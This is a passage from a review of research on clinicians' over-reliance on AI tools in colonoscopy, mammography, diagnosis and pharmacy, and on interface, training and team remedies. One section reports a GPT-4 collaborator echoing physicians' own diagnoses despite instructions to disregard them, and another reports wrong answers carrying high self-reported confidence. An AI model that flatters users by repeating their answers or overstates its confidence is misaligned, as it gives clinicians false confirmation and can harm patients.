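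The study had no comparison centres that never introduced the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, might have caused the fall. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing.

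The mix of patients changed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% against 38%), which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and patients from the waiting list may have differed in other ways.

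The detection rate with the software on also gives some reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. A meta-analysis the researchers cite found that such software usually raises detection by about 8 points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect the software to bring them back to roughly their old rate of 28.4% or above it, but their rate with the software was 25.3%. Rushed doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower the rate both with and without the software. This is only suggestive, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

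The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

### Attempts to find the same effect

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, leaving out smaller growths because they rarely become dangerous.

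| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. The apparent gain among the inexperienced doctors nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, largely because the three who did the fewest in the last stage had started with the lowest rates. But the study can't rule out a meaningful loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. If they were mostly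 ignoring it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the software away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary. A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues makes that explanation less convincing. In it, 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with the software and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), detection without the software did not decline after its introduction, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But improvement from ordinary practice over three years could have hidden a small loss, and the study wasn't randomized.

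### Lost skills, missing skills and bad habits

"Deskilling" can refer to several problems. A doctor may lose the ability to recognize a subtle polyp. A trainee may never learn to recognize one because the software always points it out first. Or a doctor may keep the skill but pick up a bad habit from the tool, such as waiting for a box to appear instead of searching the whole screen. Practice without the software might restore a lost skill, but a doctor with a bad habit also needs to know that she has it.

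Of the three colonoscopy studies that looked for lost skill, one found a decline and two didn't. The decline, in the Polish study, may not have been a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, and they use this to discount other trends over time. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors lost much skill because of the software. Their explanation for the decline is that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without them, which sounds more like a change in attention than in ability.

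Some direct evidence shows that people search differently when they have or expect help from software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had polyp-detection software, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. Neither experiment shows that the change lasts after the help is gone.

The Norwegian trainees are the best evidence here on whether people fail to acquire a skill. They did not get worse, but we might expect trainees to improve over the 17 months or so between their first and last stages. The software may have slowed their learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group of trainees who learned without the software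 would have helped settle this. The estimate is also imprecise, because three of the seven trainees performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

### How results can improve while readers still make errors

A tool that somewhat weakens unaided skill can still be worth using, so its overall effect on patients matters too. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study that compared 42 American veterans' hospitals and clinics, randomly selected to receive the software, with 97 others, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection was significantly higher with the software, whatever the doctor's skill level. Doctors coming to depend on the software and then doing badly without it would not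 easily explain this gain, because the comparison facilities had not received it through the study.

Higher detection doesn't guarantee fewer cancers. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas are very small, and doctors using the software also remove more harmless polyps. No randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it. An analysis of American health records, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), found that interval cancers, those that appear between scheduled examinations, occurred at nearly half the rate after AI-assisted colonoscopy. But the comparison was with earlier practice, so the analysis has much the same weakness as the Polish study, though its result favours AI.

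Sánchez reports that the randomized MASAI mammography trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than standard reading. It also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

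In the trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers might therefore have been ones that standard screening would have found at the next round, or that would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much women benefited from the extra detections.

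An overall improvement can hide errors that the software causes. Suppose 80 women in a group of 10,000 have breast cancer. At the rates in MASAI, standard reading would find about 59 of the cancers and AI-supported reading about 64. The software could have produced this gain of 5 by helping radiologists find 5 more cancers without causing them to miss any. It could also have helped them find 15 that they would have missed, and led them to miss 10 that they would have found. We can't tell from MASAI which happened, because each woman's mammogram was read in only one of the two ways.

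The trial's good result can be consistent with the mammography experiment in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. If the software is seldom wrong in real screening, radiologists will make few such errors, however easily they are misled. They may even be right to check the software less, because checking would catch few errors for the effort it takes.

MASAI also randomized women rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI, habits from AI-supported reading could have affected their standard reading and made the AI's benefit look larger than it was. Randomizing whole screening centres, as the veterans' study did with colonoscopy, would largely avoid this problem.

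## Which interface designs and training reduce over-reliance

A hospital can try to help clinicians catch more of a tool's mistakes by training them, or by changing when the advice appears, what information comes with it, or how much work it takes to accept. Any of these measures can backfire, because clinicians who become warier of a tool may also reject more of its good advice.

The invented doctor who read 100 chest X-rays switched to the tool's answer in 6 of the 15 cases where only she had been right, and in 18 of the 30 where only the tool was right. If a warning made her half as likely to switch in both situations, her over-reliance would fall from 40% to 20%, but she would correct 9 of her own mistakes instead of 18, and her score would drop from 72 to 66. A remedy raises her score only if it prevents more bad switches than good ones.

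### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the tool's can compare the two, which might make her harder to mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a collaborator. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and those answers. They could revise their answers after reading its analysis.

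Physicians who saw the AI's view before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's view. Both orders helped, and the 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

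This doesn't show that seeing the AI first makes physicians better judges of its advice. The AI scored 87% by itself, so anything that made physicians defer to it more would probably have raised their scores. The study planted no errors and compared average scores, which combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Its closest measure of harm comes from the second group, whose scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physicians saw the AI's view and rose in 52. The first group had no earlier answers to compare, so we can't tell whether seeing the AI first did more or less harm than seeing it second.

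Answering first also created a problem, because the AI received the physician's answers. The researchers had told it to disregard them, but in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, she may take that as confirmation. Software could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives her answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgements independently, but this is untested.

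In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians working on the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the better result. That may be right, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI (8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial) and had to paste in the whole case, so the AI always had the full information.

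People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice may still change it without looking at the evidence again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

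### Making people work for the advice

Having to answer before seeing the algorithm's advice is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety measures in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

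In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such features online with 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. With one forcing feature, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. With another, they answered before seeing it, and with the third, they waited 30 seconds for it while a message said the AI was processing the image.

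When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing feature. No forcing feature was significantly better than the others. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
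| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. It suggests that forcing lowered performance by about 5 points when the AI was right. This nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, because wrong suggestions were less common. Even with forcing, people who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than people with no AI.

If forcing lowers accuracy by 5 points when the tool is right and raises it by 19 points when the tool is wrong, it improves overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than about 21% of cases (5 / (5 + 19)). With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be zero, and in medicine, changing a right answer to a wrong one may matter more than failing to correct a wrong one. Still, a hospital with an accurate tool shouldn't assume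 that a remedy will help because it worked in an experiment where the tool was often wrong.

Forcing features also take time and annoy people. A 30-second wait per scan would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans. Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing features than without them (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

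Making people pause does not guarantee that they will think. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they said they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the half who enjoyed it more got the complete answer right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The other half got it right 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, although both halves got better at identifying the ingredient. The people who benefited most also liked forcing less.

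The researchers suggest using cognitive forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time, but the software would need a way to detect those cases.

### Explaining the advice

Developers often hope that people will catch a tool's mistakes if they can see how it reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw image-based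 explanations that highlighted what the model was using.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference, added to the harm, or undone up to about two-thirds of it.

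According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these clinicians saw images that showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, but they may not realize that a highlighted patch refers to bone, because bone and lung overlap on a chest X-ray.

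Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a more general reason for such failures. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She can then benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than she is, because she can accept its good routes and reject the rest. (This works better for some answers than for others. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way through.)

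Most explanations describe what influenced the model rather than helping people verify its answer. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three, person and AI together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, so their classification may not have been independent of the results.

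If this argument is right, explanations will help much more with some medical advice than with the rest. A drug warning could display the relevant sentence from the drug reference next to the patient's kidney result, so a doctor could quickly compare the two. A sepsis score is harder to check. If the software shows that heart rate and age contributed most, the doctor knows more about the score but still has to work out whether the patient has sepsis.

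Later medical experiments have also found little benefit from explaining the model's workings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when an image also marked what had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses, and the AI's suggestions influenced them no more with a simple explanation than without one. Whether the explanations changed a doctor's prescriptions was unrelated to how useful the doctor said they were.

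Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, report a more encouraging result. Their 121 clinicians judged cases from descriptions and photographs of throats, and were more accurate with an explained AI prediction than with a standard symptom score. But the AI was right every time, so agreeing with it could only improve accuracy, and no group saw its predictions without an explanation. The clinicians also trusted the AI less than the symptom score and asked for more in-person tests, even though its predictions were correct.

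### Showing how sure the tool is

Showing how uncertain each of a tool's answers is could let people concentrate their checks on the doubtful ones. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this on a routine pharmacy task, checking that filled bottles contain the right pills. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. For 15 of them, the AI showed whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other 15 also saw a chart of the model's probabilities for its predictions. The researchers lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

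The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. Each figure without AI is an average for either all correctly filled bottles or all wrongly filled ones.

| What the AI advised | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a wrong drug (right advice) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accepting a right drug (right advice) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
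| Rejecting a right drug (wrong advice) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accepting a wrong drug (wrong advice) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Pharmacists who saw the confidence display did better with both kinds of wrong advice. But each pharmacist saw the most dangerous kind only twice, so the accuracy rates of 83.3% with the display and 76.7% without it represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

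Pharmacists with the display did worse when the AI correctly approved a drug. They wrongly rejected about 6% of these bottles, compared with fewer than 1% for pharmacists without it. They also made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1% against 94.2%), although they were faster in most situations. The groups were made up of different people, with 15 in each, so some of these differences may come from the pharmacists rather than the display.

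In a real pharmacy, nearly all bottles contain the right drug. Suppose 15 in 1,000 don't, and the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, people using the display would needlessly reject about 50 more bottles per 1,000 and catch about 0.6 more wrong drugs, or roughly 80 extra checks for each additional catch. That could still be worthwhile if a second check is quick and the wrong drug could kill someone.

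Giving a single accuracy figure for the whole tool is simpler but seems to achieve less. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, although it was always the same system, right about 93% of the time. People did about equally well whichever description they read, and the lower figure did not help them catch significantly more of the AI's errors. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But even a figure that people take seriously can only make them more or less trusting in general, because it doesn't show them which answers are wrong.

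In another of their experiments, 75 people saw the AI's similarity score for the two faces. This made them more accurate when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. People can't tell from the score which answers to doubt unless they know the system's cut-off, which was 60%. Scores near the cut-off are doubtful, while a score of 25% indicates a clear mismatch, not low confidence.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

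*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also received a nudge, a change in how the screen presents a decision that leaves people free to choose. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

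According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to set the light by prompting three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The overall score can't show whether the nudge also made physicians reject good advice in the other three cases, or how much each of its two parts contributed. The face-matching result suggests that the accuracy figure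 alone would have done little.

The lights may be less reliable outside the trial. The researchers wrote the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. A model that could diagnose the case correctly had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes the mistake, GPT-5.1 is more likely to rate the answer as plausible, and the other two models may make the same mistake for the same reason. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also warns that a wrong answer may come with high self-reported confidence.

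Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the light turns red for 20% of its right answers. If the light also turns red for 90% of the wrong answers, only 10 of the 730 answers without a red light are wrong, or 1.4%. But if the models share most of the tool's mistakes, so that the light turns red for only 40% of them, 60 of the 780 answers without a red light are wrong. That is 7.7%, not much better than the tool's overall error rate of 10%. In that case, a doctor who skipped her checks whenever the light wasn't red would miss most of the errors.

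Red lights would also be less informative than in the trial. When half the recommendations are wrong, a light that turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones is right 82% of the times it turns red. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, a red light is right only a third of the time, and clinicians might start to ignore it, as staff seem to have done with many sepsis alerts. A hospital could test such a light before relying on it by running it on past cases in which the tool made its own mistakes.

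### What training can add

The physicians in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had taken courses on using language models, but neither trial included an untrained group, so neither could show whether the courses helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that included a lecture on AI's limits and practice with a chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is limited.

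Warnings that a tool can be wrong are easy to give, but people still make many errors after receiving them. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students had been told that alerts could be incorrect, and many still missed unsafe drugs. In a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, summarized by Kokje and colleagues, some participants were told to ignore the AI. They were still more accurate when its answers were right, so it evidently influenced them anyway. In NASA-funded research, more specific teaching about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

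Practice with a tool that makes no mistakes can make over-reliance worse. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, participants first completed a round in which the AI was always right and they received feedback on their performance. They then relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. A supplier's demonstration with hand-picked successes might have the same effect on hospital staff.

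Practising on the tool's actual errors should be more useful than a general warning, because clinicians could learn which kinds of case to check. But if the practice cases are mostly errors, clinicians may lose confidence in the tool altogether, as people did after watching a forecasting model make mistakes. Training would therefore probably work better if it also included cases the tool gets right, gave the correct answer after every case and stated how often the tool errs in normal use.

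So far, the evidence for this kind of practice comes more from such related findings than from trials with clinicians. The practice would also take ongoing work, because a software update can remove the errors that staff have learned to look for and introduce new ones.

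## Whether a second person catches the tool's errors

Interface changes and training can help one clinician check a tool's advice better, and a hospital can also have a second person check it. Airliners carry two pilots, and in many screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. A second person helps only if she notices some of the tool's errors that her colleague misses and her objection then changes the decision. In experiments, pairs and groups often fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

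### What two checkers should catch

Suppose a tool gives a wrong recommendation, and a careful person checking it has a 30% chance of missing the error. If two such people check independently, and either can stop the error, it gets through only when both miss it, which has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3).

Two people's misses are rarely independent, though. If *p* is each checker's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

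chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5% of errors. With a correlation of 1, it misses 30%, because the second person catches none of the errors the first one misses.

Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the tool's errors are obvious, so that each person misses 5% of them, and half are subtle, so that each misses 55%. Each person's overall miss rate is still 30%, but neither person catches about 15% of all errors, a correlation of about 0.3. The correlation will probably be higher if both see the tool's answer before looking at the case, or if one sees that the other has already approved it.

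People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into one's own. The table shows the effect if social loafing raises each person's miss rate from 30% to 45%.

| Each checker's miss rate | Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
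| 45% | 0 | 20.3% |
| 45% | 0.5 | 32.6% |

In the last row, two people miss more errors than one careful person would. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens once loafing raises each person's miss rate above about 42%.

Letting either person stop a recommendation also means that more good ones are stopped. If two people check independently and each wrongly objects to 10% of good recommendations, together they will stop 19% of them.

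### Pairs in a simulated cockpit

Older research suggested that a second person might help or harm. People often do familiar tasks better in front of others, which could make two people monitoring together more alert than one. But Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

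Skitka's team tested pairs with the same flight simulation and the same kind of imperfect aid as in her study of students working alone. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person made no significant difference to either.

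The study was large enough to detect a big benefit from a second person, but a benefit of half an error could easily have gone unnoticed. If the students in a pair had checked independently, each with the same miss rate as a student working alone, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would mean about 2.6 for students alone and 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, a difference that large would very probably have been statistically significant.

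Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot followed the moving target and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. When a crew failed to respond to an event, the co-pilot may have been loafing or busy with the multiplication. She may also have noticed the event and said nothing, or told a pilot who ignored her. The researchers counted only the crew's responses, so these explanations are hard to separate.

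Training reduced some errors, although adding a second person did not. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction was less effective (3.31), and adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no significant effect. The best-trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and no form of training significantly reduced omission errors.

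Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a parallel NASA simulation. However, every crew had two members, so the simulation can't show whether a pilot working alone would have done worse.

The psychologist Dietlind Cymek studied loafing more directly in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared responsibility for monitoring an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who had sole responsibility. This is the pattern in the lower half of the table, but the participants were strangers in a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how much less two experienced colleagues would check.

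### Groups that discuss the tool's advice

Unlike the students in the cockpit, who had separate roles, the members of a jury or a case conference all consider the same question and have to agree on an answer. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, studied this kind of group with 326 American online workers. Participants read profiles of real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that courts in several American states have used.

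After some practice cases with feedback, 93 people working alone judged six defendants. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each defendant in a chatroom until all their members chose the same answer. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the tool's answer when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the tool's answer when it was right | 37% | 24% |
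| Correct decisions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups agreed with the tool more often whether it was right or wrong. The small difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. (The 53% and 68% follow the older convention for over-reliance, so they include people who would have been wrong without the tool.)

The groups' extra deference made little difference to accuracy because COMPAS was right for only about 57% of the profiles. If it had been right for 90% and people had behaved in the same way, groups would have been about 10 points more accurate than individuals. That gain would have come from accepting more of its correct advice, and groups would still have accepted more of its errors than individuals.

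One reason may be that some groups opened the discussion with the tool's prediction and some used it to settle disagreements, as the chat logs show. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A calculation shows how much this habit could matter. Suppose that members judge independently and follow the tool as often as individuals did, that groups of three go with their majority, and that pairs side with the tool whenever they disagree. With the study's mix of pairs and threes, groups would then follow 65% of wrong predictions and reject 23% of right ones. The actual figures were 68% and 24%. Real discussions are messier, and the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that groups can defer more than individuals even if no member becomes more trusting, because pairs that disagree side with the tool.

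Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the tool (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were also about 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points. However, two other main measures of fairness showed no significant difference.

Mixing people with different outlooks did not clearly help. Groups relied less on COMPAS when their members had differed, in an earlier task, in how much weight they gave to a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge, but these groups were no more accurate.

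The groups and individuals may not have been fully comparable. Twenty-two of the people who worked alone did so because the researchers could not find them a group, and the software removed group members who stopped taking part. The participants were also laypeople who met once, and both they and the tool did poorly on the task.

### Adding a second opinion

A person can get a second opinion without having to reach a joint decision. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and some also saw another online worker's answer.

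In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw the peer's answer followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Both effects were stronger when the peer disagreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and decisions took longer. The results were much the same in the second experiment, with 516 people, when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI, so the opinion's content evidently mattered more than its supposed source.

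When a peer disagrees with a tool, the peer is often the one who is wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a peer is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree 340 times. The tool will be right in 270 of those disagreements and wrong in 70, so someone who takes each disagreement as a sign that the tool has failed will usually be mistaken. If the tool is also right in only 70% of cases, each will be right in half of their disagreements.

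The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could ask for a peer's opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting right advice more often, but only when peers agreed with the AI fairly often. This is encouraging because people seem to have had some sense of which cases deserved a second look. But people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers didn't account for.

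A second opinion from another AI might cost a hospital less than one from a person. In an online experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI systems. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered each of 50 questions before and after seeing the advice. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the questions, and participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

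People were more accurate with three AIs than with one when predicting income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but three AIs made no significant difference for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The researchers built the AIs for each task from the same 500 training cases, so the AIs' errors were not independent. If they had been, someone who always followed the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five.

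Participants relied heavily on whether the AIs agreed. The table shows what happened when a participant's first answer differed from the answer given by most of the three AIs.

| Task | How the AIs voted | Gave up a right answer when the majority was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 to 0 | 79% | 10% |
| Income | 2 to 1 | 40% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 3 to 0 | 58% | 46% |
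| Reoffending | 2 to 1 | 25% | 69% |
| Dating | 3 to 0 | 68% | 41% |
| Dating | 2 to 1 | 35% | 63% |

When one AI disagreed with the other two, people were much less likely to follow a wrong majority, but they also ignored a correct majority more often. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a human peer. The researchers didn't choose which questions would split the AIs, so differences between the questions may explain some of the effect. With five AIs, people who saw a three-to-two split were no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

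People can reasonably trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one, but how much more depends on why its members agree. Three systems that learned from the same records may make the same errors, and agreement among three assistants that run on one model adds little evidence, even if they have different names. In a further experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs faces, names and a conversational style, but this did not change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

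### Pooling opinions by a fixed rule

In a discussion, one person's view can influence the others before they have thought the case through. Statistical pooling avoids this by collecting each person's answer separately and combining the answers by a rule. Hospitals mostly rely on discussion, in team rounds, case conferences and tumour boards. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* notes that there is little evidence on how much such group approaches improve diagnosis.

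Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, reanalysed two British experiments, one in which 260 family doctors diagnosed written cases and one in which 30 diagnosed actors playing patients. They simulated thousands of groups of three to nine doctors. Each group's most common diagnosis was more accurate, on average, than a single doctor's, and larger groups did better. Accuracy was highest when the doctors had also seen a list of possible diagnoses from a decision aid early in the consultation. So pooling can improve accuracy even when every member has used the same tool.

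Other rules did worse. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped a little with the written cases but not with the actors. Choosing the most experienced doctor's diagnosis generally lowered accuracy.

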